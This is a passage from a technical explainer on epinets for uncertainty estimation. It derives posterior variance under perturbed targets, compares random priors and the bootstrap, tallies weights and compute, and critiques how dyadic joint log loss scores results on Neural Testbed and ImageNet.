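where ζ is the base network's output, η is a trainable vector, and p is the prior network's fixed random vector of length 1. Write w for η + p. The components of z are independent with variance 1, so the variance of the predictions across z is the squared length of w, written |w|². When η is zero, the variance is 1, as the prior requires.

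Training minimises the perturbed squared loss, averaged over z and summed over the ratings, plus weight decay:

Σᵢ average over z of (ζ + w · z − yᵢ − cᵢ · z)² + ζ² + |η|².

Since z has mean zero, the average for each rating splits into two parts:

(ζ − yᵢ)² + |w − cᵢ|².

The base output ζ appears only in one part and w only in the other, so we can minimise over each separately. Setting the derivatives to zero, with η = w − p in the weight decay, gives

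ζ = (y₁ + … + y_N) / (N + 1),

w = (p + c₁ + … + c_N) / (N + 1).

The base output is exactly the posterior mean. The numerator of w is a sum of N + 1 random vectors of length 1. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared length of their sum is close to N + 1. The variance across z is therefore close to

(N + 1) / (N + 1)² = 1 / (N + 1),

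which is the exact posterior variance.

If the targets are not perturbed, the vectors cᵢ drop out. Then w = p/(N + 1), and the variance across z is 1/(N + 1)²:

| Number of ratings | Exact posterior variance | Perturbed targets, large index dimension | Plain squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

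With four ratings, the plain loss leaves a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.2, so it understates ignorance by a factor of five. The 0.04 comes from the prior, and the missing 0.16 comes from noise in the ratings. If all four ratings happen to be high, the estimate will be too high. Every version fits the same four ratings, so they all share this error and their disagreement does not reflect it.

The index dimension matters because random vectors in a small space are often far from perpendicular. With four ratings and perturbed targets, the variance across z averages 0.2 over different choices of the random vectors, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 for eight index components, as on the Testbed, and 0.05 for 30, as on ImageNet. An ensemble avoids this problem because each member can have its own independent noise. In the 2018 paper, Osband and colleagues proved that a linear model with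 its own random prior, trained on noisy targets, is an exact draw from the posterior.

The strength of weight decay also has to depend on the amount of data. The loss at the start of this section includes the penalty for every example, so a fixed λ keeps the same balance between data and penalty at any dataset size. Training on two copies of every example would then give the same weights and the same disagreement as training on one. In the theorem, λ is instead the noise variance divided by the product of N and the prior variance, so λ is 1/N in the rating example. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* gets the same effect by adding the penalty once to a sum over all the data.

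Osband and colleagues call the theorem a sanity check. It assumes a linear model, perturbed targets, known variances for the noise and the prior, and an index with ever more components. Their classifiers are nonlinear, use the plain log loss and have 8 or 30 index components. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that these classifiers disagree by the right amount, and the factor of N + 1 doesn't apply to them.

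### When the bootstrap helps

A larger prior can sometimes make up for the missing noise. In the rating example, a prior network with variance N + 1 instead of 1 would give the right answer under the plain loss. With four ratings, the variance across z would be 5/25 = 0.2. This correction depends on N, so the developer has to change the prior as data accumulate. On the Testbed, the team adjusted both the prior scale and the weight decay roughly according to the number of examples and the amount of noise.

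One prior scale cannot suit every input, though. Suppose the network has four ratings of an ink drawing and none of a chalk drawing, and the two true averages are independent. The posterior variances should be 0.2 and 1. A prior variance of 1 gives 0.04 and 1, while a prior variance of 5 gives 0.2 and 5. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, turned this problem into a general lower bound for linear ensembles that use priors but no bootstrap. If the ensemble has the right mean, its expected distance from the exact posterior is at least

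½ × Σᵢ ln((1 + Tγ̄) / (1 + Tγᵢ)).

Here T is the number of examples, γᵢ is the expected ratio of signal to noise in direction i of the input space, and γ̄ is the average of the γᵢ. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The bound is zero if all the ratios are equal and grows as they become more unequal. In the example with two drawings, Tγᵢ corresponds to 4 for ink and 0 for chalk. The formula gives 0.29 nats, which the ensemble reaches with a prior variance of 3. The ink variance is then too small, at 0.12, and the chalk variance too large, at 3.

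Dwaracherla and colleagues then compared three kinds of neural-network ensemble, because earlier papers disagreed about whether random priors or the bootstrap were worth adding. The first used only different random starts, the second added random priors, and the third used both priors and the bootstrap. In a linear model, at least, random starts alone are not enough, because all the members converge to the same solution.

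On Testbed problems with 100 input dimensions, ensembles of 100 networks made about the same marginal predictions as a single network. The priors greatly improved joint predictions when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, and adding the bootstrap then gave no further improvement. The ensemble with the bootstrap did best when they had to use the same settings for every problem. The bootstrap may therefore help someone who cannot tune the prior scale for each dataset.

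The researchers next made the noise uneven by switching a quarter of one class's training labels to the other class. Even after tuning, the bootstrap now improved joint predictions but not marginal ones. With 10 input dimensions, the gain appeared mainly at intermediate amounts of data. The prior dominates when there are very few examples, and little uncertainty remains when there are very many.

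Results on the CIFAR-10 pictures were similar. Random priors clearly improved joint predictions on average over training sets of 10 to 50,000 pictures, but the bootstrap gave no further benefit. Leaving out half of the examples for each network made predictions worse. In another test, the researchers changed a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes. There, the priors made almost no difference, but leaving out 10% or 25% of the examples for each network clearly improved joint predictions. The tests with changed labels used only ten networks per ensemble and five random seeds.

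Better uncertainty estimates also led to better choices in a small simulation with four actions, where the reward noise depended on the action. Random initialization alone did far worse than the other methods, and combining priors with the bootstrap did best.

These experiments used ensembles, so they are indirect evidence about epinets. They suggest that the plain loss is reasonable for cleanly labelled photographs but riskier when some kinds of input have much noisier labels than others.

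### Targets that come from the network itself

In reinforcement learning, part of the training target is the network's own prediction. A common method trains the estimated value of an action to match the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* uses the same z in the prediction and in the target. Each version of the network then learns from its own estimate of the future, so disagreement about a later state can spread to the actions that lead there.

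Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that this can let the prior interfere with learning the rewards. Write g for the fixed prior, s and a for the current state and action, and s′ and a′ for the next ones. After moving the prior terms to one side, the trainable network in effect learns from a reward of

r + γ g(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z),

where r is the real reward and γ here is the discount factor. The difference between the two prior terms is random and has nothing to do with the task, so it acts as extra noise in the reward.

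Their solution was to train three parts with separate losses. A base network learns values from the real rewards, a second network cancels the prior in states the program has visited, and a third carries the remaining disagreement back from later states to earlier ones. They tested this on a simulated cart that must swing up a pole, using experience from a fixed policy. At every prior smoothness they tried, separate losses made the disagreement identify rarely visited states better and track errors in the estimated values more closely. On a simulated running robot, both improvements appeared only when the prior was smooth enough.

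## What does an epinet cost, and which settings matter most?

An epinet requires extra weights, extra passes over the training data and extra arithmetic for each prediction. On ImageNet, these additions are small compared with what an ensemble requires. The quality of the epinet's joint predictions depends on a few settings, above all the prior scale α, which multiplies the prior network's output.

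### Weights

ResNet-50, the smallest of the four ImageNet base networks, gives the epinet 2,048 features. The learnable network takes these and the 30 index values, passes them to 50 hidden units and outputs a matrix of 30 × 1,000 values. With one weight per connection and one constant per unit, its two layers have

2,078 × 50 + 50 = 103,950 weights and

50 × 30,000 + 30,000 = 1,530,000 weights.

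The part of the prior that works on features has the same structure and therefore the same size. The 30 convolutional priors have only about 5,000 weights each in their filters, but each also has a larger final layer that produces 1,000 logits. The size of that layer depends on whether the program pads the edges of the picture. For pictures 224 pixels square, the counts are:

| Part | Weights (millions) | Trained with the epinet? |
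|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | No |
| Learnable network | 1.6 | Yes |
| Prior on features | 1.6 | No |
| Priors on pixels | 2.3 without padding, 6.2 with it | No |
| Total | 31 to 35 | |

The total is 1.2 to 1.4 times the size of one ResNet-50, so the model has fewer weights than two ensemble members, as Osband and colleagues claim. An ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s has 2.56 billion weights. Deeper ResNets also have 2,048 features, so the epinet doesn't get bigger with them. It adds 9% to 16% to the roughly 60 million weights of ResNet-152.

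An epinet adds proportionally more weights when the base network is small. On Neural Testbed problems with 100 input dimensions, the base network has 7,702 weights and the epinet 7,257, so the whole model is 1.94 times the size of the base. The learnable network's last layer also grows in proportion to the number of classes. With 100,000 possible outputs, roughly the vocabulary size of a language model, the ImageNet design would need 150 million weights in that layer alone.

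### Training

The epinet trained for nine passes over ImageNet, compared with 90 for the ResNets, on the same hardware and with the same batch size. Each pass also took less computation, because the frozen base network only had to compute its outputs. By a common rule of thumb, computing gradients takes twice as much work as computing outputs, so training the epinet took an estimated 3% to 4% of the computation used to train the base network. Training a 100-member ensemble takes 9,000 full passes.

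These figures don't include the search for good settings. Each new prior scale requires another training run, so trying ten would take about a third as much compute as training a ResNet-50. DeepMind has released a trained ImageNet epinet and its base network, so researchers who only want to study its predictions can skip both the training and the search.

### Prediction

The base network runs once per input, however many values of z the program draws, because its logits and features don't depend on z. The convolutional priors also run once, since a new z changes only the weights in their sum. Only the learnable network and the matching prior, which take z as an input, run again for each draw. By contrast, an ensemble has to run a whole network for each member. Dropout adds no weights, but it also has to run the whole network for each sample, and it needed ten full passes in the ImageNet comparison.

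ResNet-50 performs about 4.1 billion multiplications per picture. Each draw of z takes about 3.3 million more, nearly all in the last layers of the two small networks, and the convolutional priors add a fixed 0.09 billion if they use padding. The cost therefore depends on the number of draws:

| Draws of z | Epinet multiplications (billions) | Epinet's share of the total | Total, relative to one ResNet-50 |
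|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 9% | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 45% | 1.83 |
| 3,000 | 10.0 | 71% | 3.43 |

Osband and colleagues write that 1,000 draws take less than 50% of the computation of "the total network". For ResNet-50, this is correct only if the total includes both the base network and the epinet, because the epinet uses 83% as much computation as ResNet-50 alone. The claim that a base network and its epinet together use less computation than two ensemble members is also true for ResNet-50 at 1,000 draws, but only up to about 1,200. The epinet's share is smaller with larger base networks. For ResNet-152, it is about 23% of the total at 1,000 draws. The draws can also run in parallel, so on some chips they may take no extra time.

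The team varied the number of draws from 10 to 3,000. Marginal predictions were never better than the base network's. Joint predictions improved even with few draws and were still improving beyond 1,000.

Joint predictions need more draws because a few versions of the predictor can account for most of the probability of a long list of labels. Suppose one version in 100 assigns the observed list a probability of 1, and each of the others assigns it 0.001. The exact joint log loss is 4.51. With ten draws, the program usually misses that one version, and the estimated loss averages 6.46. With 1,000 draws, it averages 4.55.

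The number of draws needed also depends on the decision. Wang-Henderson and colleagues used epinets to choose batches of molecules for testing, and estimated how potent the best molecule in a batch would be. The error in this estimate became negligible once the number of draws was proportional to the square of the batch size (625 for a batch of 25). Another criterion, the probability that the batch contains the best molecule available, needs draws in proportion to the square of the number of candidates, which is impractical for a large library.

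*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* avoids sampling indices by making both the learnable and prior networks linear in the index z. The covariance between the estimated values of any two actions is then a dot product, as it was for the three drawings earlier. On a simulated moon-landing task, one training epoch took 0.10 seconds with this shortcut and 0.60 seconds with sampled indices. Three ensemble methods took 0.35 to 0.56 seconds, so the sampled epinet was the slowest. An epinet saves time by not rerunning the base network, and that saving is small when the base network is small.

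The shortcut did not noticeably hurt the results, with average scores within two points of the sampled version's on a scale where 100 matches a reference policy. A classifier would still need several draws of z to average its softmax probabilities, but each draw would only require multiplying a stored matrix by the new z. For the ImageNet learnable network, that takes 30,000 multiplications per draw instead of 1.6 million.

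### What happens when the settings change

Osband and colleagues ran ablations, changing one setting at a time and leaving the others at their defaults:

| Setting | Neural Testbed | ImageNet with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger index dimension | Improves marginal and joint predictions | Improves joint predictions, but not always marginal ones |
| More hidden layers in the learnable network | Little effect | A second layer makes both worse |
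| Prior scale | Smaller values improve marginal predictions; joint ones get worse at either extreme | Results get worse quickly at large values |
| Weight decay | Very small and very large values do harm | Little effect overall; a large value improves joint predictions and slightly harms marginal ones |
| Draws of z per training step | Not varied | Little effect |
| Label smoothing | Not varied | Little effect |
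| Cooling the outputs after training | Not varied | Improves results, joint predictions most of all |

On the Testbed, widening the learnable network beyond a certain width made little difference, while widening the prior networks helped up to a point. The team suspects that the extra hidden layer on ImageNet would have performed better with more tuning.

Increasing the index dimension is the most dependable way to improve an epinet, but doubling it from 30 to 60 would roughly double the learnable network's weights and the computation for each draw.

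Changing one setting at a time can hide interactions between them. Weight decay limits how much the learnable network can cancel the prior, so strong decay has some of the same effect as a larger prior scale. This may be why strong decay on ImageNet improved joint predictions but made marginal ones slightly worse. Someone who changes either setting should probably retune the other.

Cooling means dividing all the logits by a temperature below 1, which makes each version more confident and widens the gaps between versions. In the earlier drawing example, the three draws of z gave "rabbit" probabilities of 0.953, 0.731 and 0.269. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.998, 0.881 and 0.119. Their average rises only from 0.651 to 0.666, but the predicted chance that two labels agree rises from 0.71 to 0.86. The ImageNet test of joint predictions repeats photographs with the same label each time,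 so predicting that repeated labels will agree improves the score. The gain from cooling therefore doesn't show that the epinet became better at separating ignorance from noise.

### Why the prior scale is delicate

If α is too small, the versions make similar predictions even for unfamiliar inputs, so the joint prediction is close to a product of marginal predictions. If α is too large, the versions' predictions differ by more than the missing knowledge justifies. The average prediction for an unfamiliar input then moves towards equal probabilities, and training may not fully cancel the prior on familiar inputs.

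The chalk drawings from the previous section show how each error affects the losses. This time the prior adds αz to the rabbit logit instead of 2z. Suppose the share of people who would say "rabbit" is really either 88% or 12%, with equal chances. The correct α is then 2. For comparison, take another unfamiliar drawing for which the base network's probability of 0.731 happens to be exactly right. The expected losses are:

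| α | Chalk, marginal loss | Chalk, joint loss on two labels | Other drawing, marginal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 1.207 | 0.614 |
| 6 | 0.693 | 1.812 | 0.690 |

For the chalk drawing, the average prediction is 0.5 for every α, so the marginal loss is constant. The right α can be found only from the joint loss, which is worse when the prior is far too large than when there is no prior. For the other drawing, any disagreement among the predictions pulls their average away from the correct 0.731, so the marginal loss is lowest when α is zero. On the Testbed, marginal predictions also improved as the prior shrank.

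### Choosing the scale from single labels

Most validation data have one label per input, which is enough to compute the marginal loss but not to tell whether two people would give the same drawing the same label. A developer who chooses α by marginal loss will tend to set it too low, and may effectively switch the epinet off.

Copying each label to create a second one causes the opposite error. In the chalk example, 21% of real pairs disagree, but copied pairs never do. The joint loss on copied pairs falls from 1.386 at α = 0 to 0.929 at α = 2 and 0.698 at α = 6, so the largest prior looks best. Copying is reasonable for clear photographs, whose labels rarely vary, but not for ambiguous drawings.

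Collecting real second labels for a small sample would solve the problem. If that is impossible, a developer could hold out a whole group of related inputs, such as every drawing in one style, and compute a joint loss across the group. Each drawing needs only one label, because the shared z links the predictions. The inputs have to be related because, as Osband and colleagues point out, the labels of randomly chosen inputs are nearly independent, so a random batch would have to be very large to be informative. The chosen scale will suit new inputs only if they are about as unfamiliar as the held-out group.

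Knowledge of the problem can narrow the search. Dwaracherla and colleagues proved that in linear regression with suitably perturbed targets, the right prior scale is the standard deviation of the unknown coefficients before any data arrive. This scale doesn't depend on the number of examples, although it does without the perturbation, as the rating example showed.

For neural networks, the same researchers searched for the best scale. They tried scales of 1, 3, 10 and 30 for their ensembles on CIFAR-10 and reported the best for each training-set size. When they changed some of the labels, they tried values from 0 to 10. These results show how much priors can help after tuning. A developer without a reliable joint score may gain less.

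### What later work did with the prior

Some later papers kept the original arrangement. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), on choosing which examples to label, reuses the Testbed epinet and treats α as the strength of the prior belief. *E-PINNs* (2025) adds epinets to networks that solve equations from physics, again with α as an adjustable setting. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* doesn't report a value for the prior scale or a comparison of scales.

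Other methods set the prior's scale differently. The pretrained prior of Wang-Henderson and colleagues gets its size and shape from the simulated functions it is trained to imitate, so the developer has to choose realistic functions instead of a multiplier. In the method of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, the network that cancels the prior is trained without the rewards, so doubling the prior should roughly double the remaining disagreement. A separate exploration weight multiplies this disagreement when the program learns which actions to take, and so can serve much of the same purpose as a prior scale. The developer still has to decide how quickly the prior varies from one input to the next.

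In *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, Muhammad and Lahlou (2025) adapt the epinet for GFlowNets, which build objects step by step and learn to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. Epinets usually sum the outputs of D small prior networks, weighted by z, but this variant uses the output of one of them chosen at random.

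This also makes the prior smaller. The standard sum has a variance of p₁² + … + p_D² across draws of z, where pᵢ is the output of network i. A random choice among the same outputs has at most 1/D of that variance. With eight networks, the standard deviation falls by a factor of at least 2.8. Some of the variant's effect could therefore come from a weaker prior. The experiments did not include a standard epinet with a smaller α, which would have tested this.

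The published pseudocode also chooses the prior network anew at every step, independently of z. The learnable network does not receive this choice as an input, so it cannot learn to cancel each prior network's contribution. With this implementation, the disagreement would persist even where data are plentiful. Such disagreement can help a program explore, but it would no longer measure ignorance.

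The tests used grids with high rewards near the four corners. On a 16 × 16 grid with 32,000 training attempts, the variant found all four, while the ordinary epinet ended about as far from the target distribution as a GFlowNet without one. The variant's advantage was smaller on larger grids with sparser rewards. On a 64 × 64 grid, the distance from the target was 40 without an epinet, 38 with the ordinary one and 36 with the variant, in units of 0.00001. On a 128 × 128 grid, the distances were 9.74, 9.14 and 9.13, so changing the prior made almost no difference.

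## How good are an epinet's joint predictions?

In tests by Osband and colleagues, epinets matched or beat much larger ensembles on joint log loss, while accuracy and marginal log loss barely changed. However, in the tests on photographs, every copy of a picture has the same label, so a predictor can score well by treating all its uncertainty as ignorance.

### Why joint predictions matter for decisions

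Two theorems by Osband and colleagues connect joint predictions to decisions. One shows that perfect marginal predictions may not be enough to choose well. Its example is a decision about two labels that are certain to be equal. Acting on a predictor with perfect marginals gives an average reward of 0.5, while the best action gives 1.

A bet on a single drawing shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone gives the drawing the same label, which is equally likely to be "rabbit" or "duck". A player can bet that two people's labels will match or that they will differ, and a winning bet pays 1. Betting on a match therefore always earns 1. But multiplying the marginal predictions gives each of the four pairs of labels a probability of 0.25, which makes both bets look equally good. A player who relies on these probabilities and picks a bet at random earns 0.5 on average. If a winning bet on different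 labels paid 1.01, the player would choose it every time and earn nothing.

The other theorem works in the opposite direction: accurate joint predictions guarantee good decisions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

lost reward ≤ √(2 × KL).

The lost reward is the expected reward of the best action minus that of the action that looks best under the joint prediction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the predicted one. It equals the expected joint log loss minus the loss of a perfect prediction.

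The bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the predicted value of any action is within √(KL/2) of its true value. In the worst case, the best action looks worse than it is by that amount and the chosen action looks better than it is by the same amount. The lost reward is then twice √(KL/2), which is √(2 × KL).

A joint error of 0.02 nats can therefore reduce reward by at most 0.2. Once the error reaches 0.5 nats, the bound is uninformative because the loss in reward cannot exceed 1. The error in the betting example is 0.69 nats, and typical errors for ten labels on the Neural Testbed are around 1 nat. The theorem is a good reason to want accurate joint predictions, but it does not show how much the improvements in these tests would increase reward.

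### Ten labels from two inputs

The simplest joint test, which scores predictions for a batch of randomly chosen inputs, does little to distinguish good joint predictions from poor ones. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bag of coins. Each coin has its own unknown probability of heads, and each toss uses a coin picked at random. If the bag holds 1,000 coins, about 96% of ten-toss batches never use the same coin twice, so a predictor that learns nothing from earlier tosses scores almost as well as the best possible one.

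Inputs with many dimensions behave like a very large bag. The researchers tested this with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. They compared the ideal predictor with one that always gave independent 50% probabilities. When inputs had five or more dimensions, the two predictors' errors differed by less than a factor of two, even on batches of 10,000 random inputs.

Repeating one input throughout the batch makes the labels related, but a predictor can then ignore the input and still get the best possible score. It only has to assume that all the coins share a single unknown probability of heads. Such a predictor would be useless for choosing between coins.

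Dyadic sampling closes this loophole by using two inputs:

1. Draw two test inputs at random. These are the anchor points.
2. Fill a batch of ten by picking one of the two anchors at random each time.
3. Compute the joint log loss on the ten labels.
4. Repeat with new anchors and average the results.

Suppose a batch contains five copies each of two unfamiliar drawings, and each drawing shows one of two animals. People agree on which animal each drawing shows, but the network has no evidence about either. If a predictor gives all copies of a drawing the same label and assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of the four possible pairs of labels, its joint loss is 1.39 nats. A predictor that treats the ten labels as independent has a loss of 6.93 nats. One that assumes both drawings show the same animal has a loss of 0.69 nats if they do, but an infinite loss if they don't.

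Testing with two anchors still can't detect some relationships among three or more inputs. For example, three drawings might include either no rabbits or exactly two, with all four possibilities equally likely. Any two labels then determine the third, but any two are independent of each other, so a predictor that treats all three as independent still gets the best possible dyadic score. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor could do very well on dyadic batches and very badly on large random ones. They argue that pairs are enough if both the true function and the predictions follow Gaussian processes, because means and covariances determine such a process.

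Exact copies also make cheating possible, because a predictor could check whether two pictures are identical. For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues therefore added an augmented version of the test, which randomly crops and flips each copy but keeps the original's label.

### Results on synthetic problems

On the Neural Testbed, a random network with two hidden layers generates the true class probabilities. Each method trains on labels drawn from these probabilities and then predicts new labels. Because the true probabilities are known, the Testbed can report KL divergence instead of raw log loss.

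The Testbed varies the label noise across problems by dividing the random network's logits by a temperature of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. If the two logits differ by 0.1 before this division, the more likely class has a probability of 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.01, 0.73 at 0.1 and 0.55 at 0.5.

The original comparison by Osband and colleagues predates the Testbed's epinet results and uses random batches of ten inputs with only two dimensions, for which dyadic sampling is unnecessary. It shows how different the marginal and joint scores can be:

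| Method | Accuracy | Marginal error (nats) | Joint error on ten labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 79.3% | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 79.3% | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

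Bayes by Backprop is a common approximation to a Bayesian neural network. Langevin sampling, which simulates draws from the Bayesian posterior and would be exact with unlimited computation, had the lowest joint error, 31% below a single network's. Adding random priors to an ensemble reduced its joint error from 1.356 to 1.015 but did not improve its marginal error. Even exact Bayesian inference would have some error here, because error is measured against a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The avoidable part of the error therefore fell by a larger percentage than the total error.

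Osband and colleagues later used dyadic sampling to test an epinet on problems with 2, 10 and 100 input dimensions. They trained each method on 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension at all three noise levels, with five random seeds for each combination, for a total of 180 problems. The epinet's joint predictions matched those of the best methods within statistical error. Ordinary ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop improved only slightly on a single network. Most methods' marginal predictions were no better than a single network's.

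Ensembles with random priors were also among the best methods, so the epinet's advantage over ordinary ensembles probably comes largely from its prior. The epinet's architecture achieves a similar result with much less computation. In the paper that introduced dyadic sampling, Osband and colleagues compared ensembles that differed only in whether they had priors. The priors helped when data were scarce, and they kept helping up to larger amounts of data when the inputs had more dimensions.

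Success on the Testbed is a modest achievement. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023), which uses the Testbed to study a different method, describes the tasks as small-scale and artificial. Osband and colleagues themselves call the Testbed a sanity check, where poor results may reveal a basic flaw but good results are not necessarily impressive.

The random networks that generate the data also have the same structure as the networks under test, which could favour some methods. To check this, the team changed the generating network's activation function and varied its width from 5 to 100 units. The methods' joint scores remained highly correlated across these changes, but their marginal scores were sometimes negatively correlated. The check did not include an epinet.

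### Results on photographs

On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues compared four sizes of ResNet, with and without an epinet, against ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-50s. A single ResNet-50 with an epinet had a lower joint log loss than the ensemble of 100. The result was similar when they cropped and flipped the copies of the test images.

The epinet changed accuracy and marginal log loss very little. The paper gives these results only as graphs. Judging by their scales, the models' error rates range from about 21% to 23% and their marginal log losses from about 0.8 to 0.9. The ensemble of 100 did better than a ResNet-50 with an epinet on both measures, but a single deeper ResNet achieved a similar improvement. For marginal predictions, total model size mattered more than whether the model was one network or many.

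The paper's comparisons also cover dropout and three other methods that avoid training a full ensemble:

- **SNGP** (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process and constrains the earlier layers so that different inputs keep different features.
- **MIMO** (multi-input multi-output) trains several small predictors inside one network, each with its own input and output layers.
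- **The heteroscedastic method** adds random noise to the logits and learns how much noise each input needs.

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) summarise the original results as showing that the epinet's joint predictions were much better than those of the alternatives. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as on ImageNet, the epinet greatly improved joint predictions but changed marginal ones little.

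The ImageNet ensembles had no random priors, although priors accounted for most of the difference between ensembles on the Testbed. Dwaracherla and colleagues also found that priors improved the joint predictions of ensembles on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet result therefore shows that an epinet can beat a large ensemble without priors, but not that it would beat an equally large ensemble with them.

Some evidence suggests that Testbed results carry over to real data. Osband and colleagues ran the seven methods in the table above on ten real datasets, including CIFAR-10 and several collections of handwritten characters. The methods' average joint scores on these datasets correlated at 0.94 with their dyadic scores on the Testbed. The methods did not differ significantly in their marginal predictions. This comparison again included no epinet, and it scored repeated inputs differently from the Testbed.

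### Copied labels and redrawn labels

If an input appears five times in a batch, a test can copy one label five times or draw five separate labels, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two predictors.

Take a drawing for which the average prediction is 0.5 for each class. One predictor treats this uncertainty as noise, so all its versions give 0.5. Others treat most or all of it as ignorance, with half of their versions favouring "rabbit" and half "duck". Their expected joint losses on five labels, in nats, are:

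| Probability of "rabbit" in the two halves | One label, copied five times | Five labels drawn from a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (all noise) | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.22 | 4.59 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.74 | 7.92 |
| 1 and 0 (all ignorance) | 0.69 | Infinite |

As the versions become more certain of opposite answers, the loss falls if the labels are copied but rises if they come from tosses of a fair coin. Five tosses produce both heads and tails 15 times out of 16, and the all-ignorance predictor gives every such mixture a probability of zero.

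The Testbed pseudocode published by Osband and colleagues draws each test label independently from the true probabilities, so repeated inputs can receive different labels. A method that mistakes noise for ignorance therefore gets a worse score on the noisier problems. The ImageNet and CIFAR tests, like those on the ten real datasets, have only one label per input, so they reuse it each time the input is repeated.

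Copying the photographs greatly affects the ImageNet scores. In one version of the test, each of the two photographs appears five times. An ordinary network multiplies its marginal predictions, so its average joint loss is ten times its marginal loss. A ResNet with a marginal loss of 0.9 therefore has a joint loss of 9.

A simple trick would reduce this loss to 1.8 without any training. For each photograph, each version of the predictor would pick one class at random, using the ResNet's probabilities, and give that class a probability of 1. The average predictions would stay the same, but five copies of a label would add no more to the loss than one copy. No predictor with the same average predictions can do better if it treats the two photographs as unrelated. Yet the trick uses no information about which photographs are ambiguous and which are merely unfamiliar. Cropping and flipping the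 copies would make them harder for a predictor to recognise, but would not remove the advantage of predicting that their labels agree.

A low joint loss on ImageNet therefore does not show that an epinet can separate ignorance from noise. The epinet may have had a lower loss than the ensembles partly because its versions disagree more, whether or not the extra disagreement reflects missing knowledge.

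Osband and colleagues reply that image datasets have very little label noise. If every photograph has one correct label, a network's uncertainty about that label is ignorance, and it is right to predict that copies of the photograph will have the same label. In the dyadic sampling paper, they note that a basic network achieves high accuracy on new examples from all ten datasets, and argue that this would be impossible if the labels were fundamentally random.

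That argument is more convincing for handwritten digits than for two of the other datasets, on wine quality and credit risk. Wines with the same measurements can get different ratings, and borrowers with the same records can differ in whether they repay. On ImageNet, the ResNets misclassify more than a fifth of the photographs, and accuracy alone does not reveal how many of these errors are due to ambiguous pictures. Even if the labels had no noise, the test would show only whether an epinet detects ignorance. Testing whether it also detects noise in photographs would require several independent labels for each one.

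### Unfamiliar and damaged photographs

An epinet might be most useful when new inputs differ from its training data. Lu and colleagues tested epinets trained on ImageNet on three harder datasets, without further training. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because they fool a ResNet-50. ImageNet-O contains images of things that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-C consists of ordinary test photographs with 16 types of damage, such as added noise, each at five levels of severity.

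The researchers compared the epinets with their base networks and with ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s. Compared with the base networks, the epinets performed as follows:

| Measure | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About the same, below 10% | – | About the same |
| Calibration | Better | – | Slightly better |
| Marginal log loss | Slightly better | – | No better |
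| Joint log loss | Much better | – | Much better |
| Detection of unknown classes | – | Better, but close to chance | – |

A larger ResNet without an epinet could match the epinet's small gain in marginal log loss on ImageNet-A. Ensembles generally did worse than epinets on the traditional measures, and much worse on joint log loss.

The joint scores again come from dyadic sampling with copied labels. This method is reasonable for ImageNet-A because the networks' uncertainty about its pictures is probably mostly ignorance, since its 200 classes were chosen so that confusing them would be an egregious mistake. The method is less reasonable for ImageNet-C, because heavy damage can make a picture ambiguous, while the test still uses the original's label.

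The networks were not severely overconfident on ImageNet-A. Their average confidence in the chosen class ranged from 34% to 42%, and they were wrong with more than 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the pictures. They did worse on ImageNet-O, whose pictures show things outside their classes. The ordinary ResNets and the ensembles were more confident about these pictures than about ordinary test photographs. The epinets did slightly better, but their confidence barely distinguished the two groups.

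In that test, Lu and colleagues treated a picture as suspicious if the highest probability in the epinet's average prediction was low. This is a purely marginal measure, which ignores the disagreement between the epinet's versions. The poor result shows that the average prediction is a weak detector of unknown classes, but it doesn't show whether the epinet's epistemic part would do better.

Adjusting the temperature did not solve these problems. When Lu and colleagues applied the temperatures that Osband and colleagues had tuned for ordinary ImageNet photographs, the epinets got worse on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, and their detection on ImageNet-O improved by less than 2%. They tested only one trained copy of each epinet, so the study does not show how much the results vary between training runs. Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets need a stronger prior to represent the possibility of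 unfamiliar inputs, and suggest training on altered pictures as one way to supply it.

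## Is the epinet's split of uncertainty calibrated?

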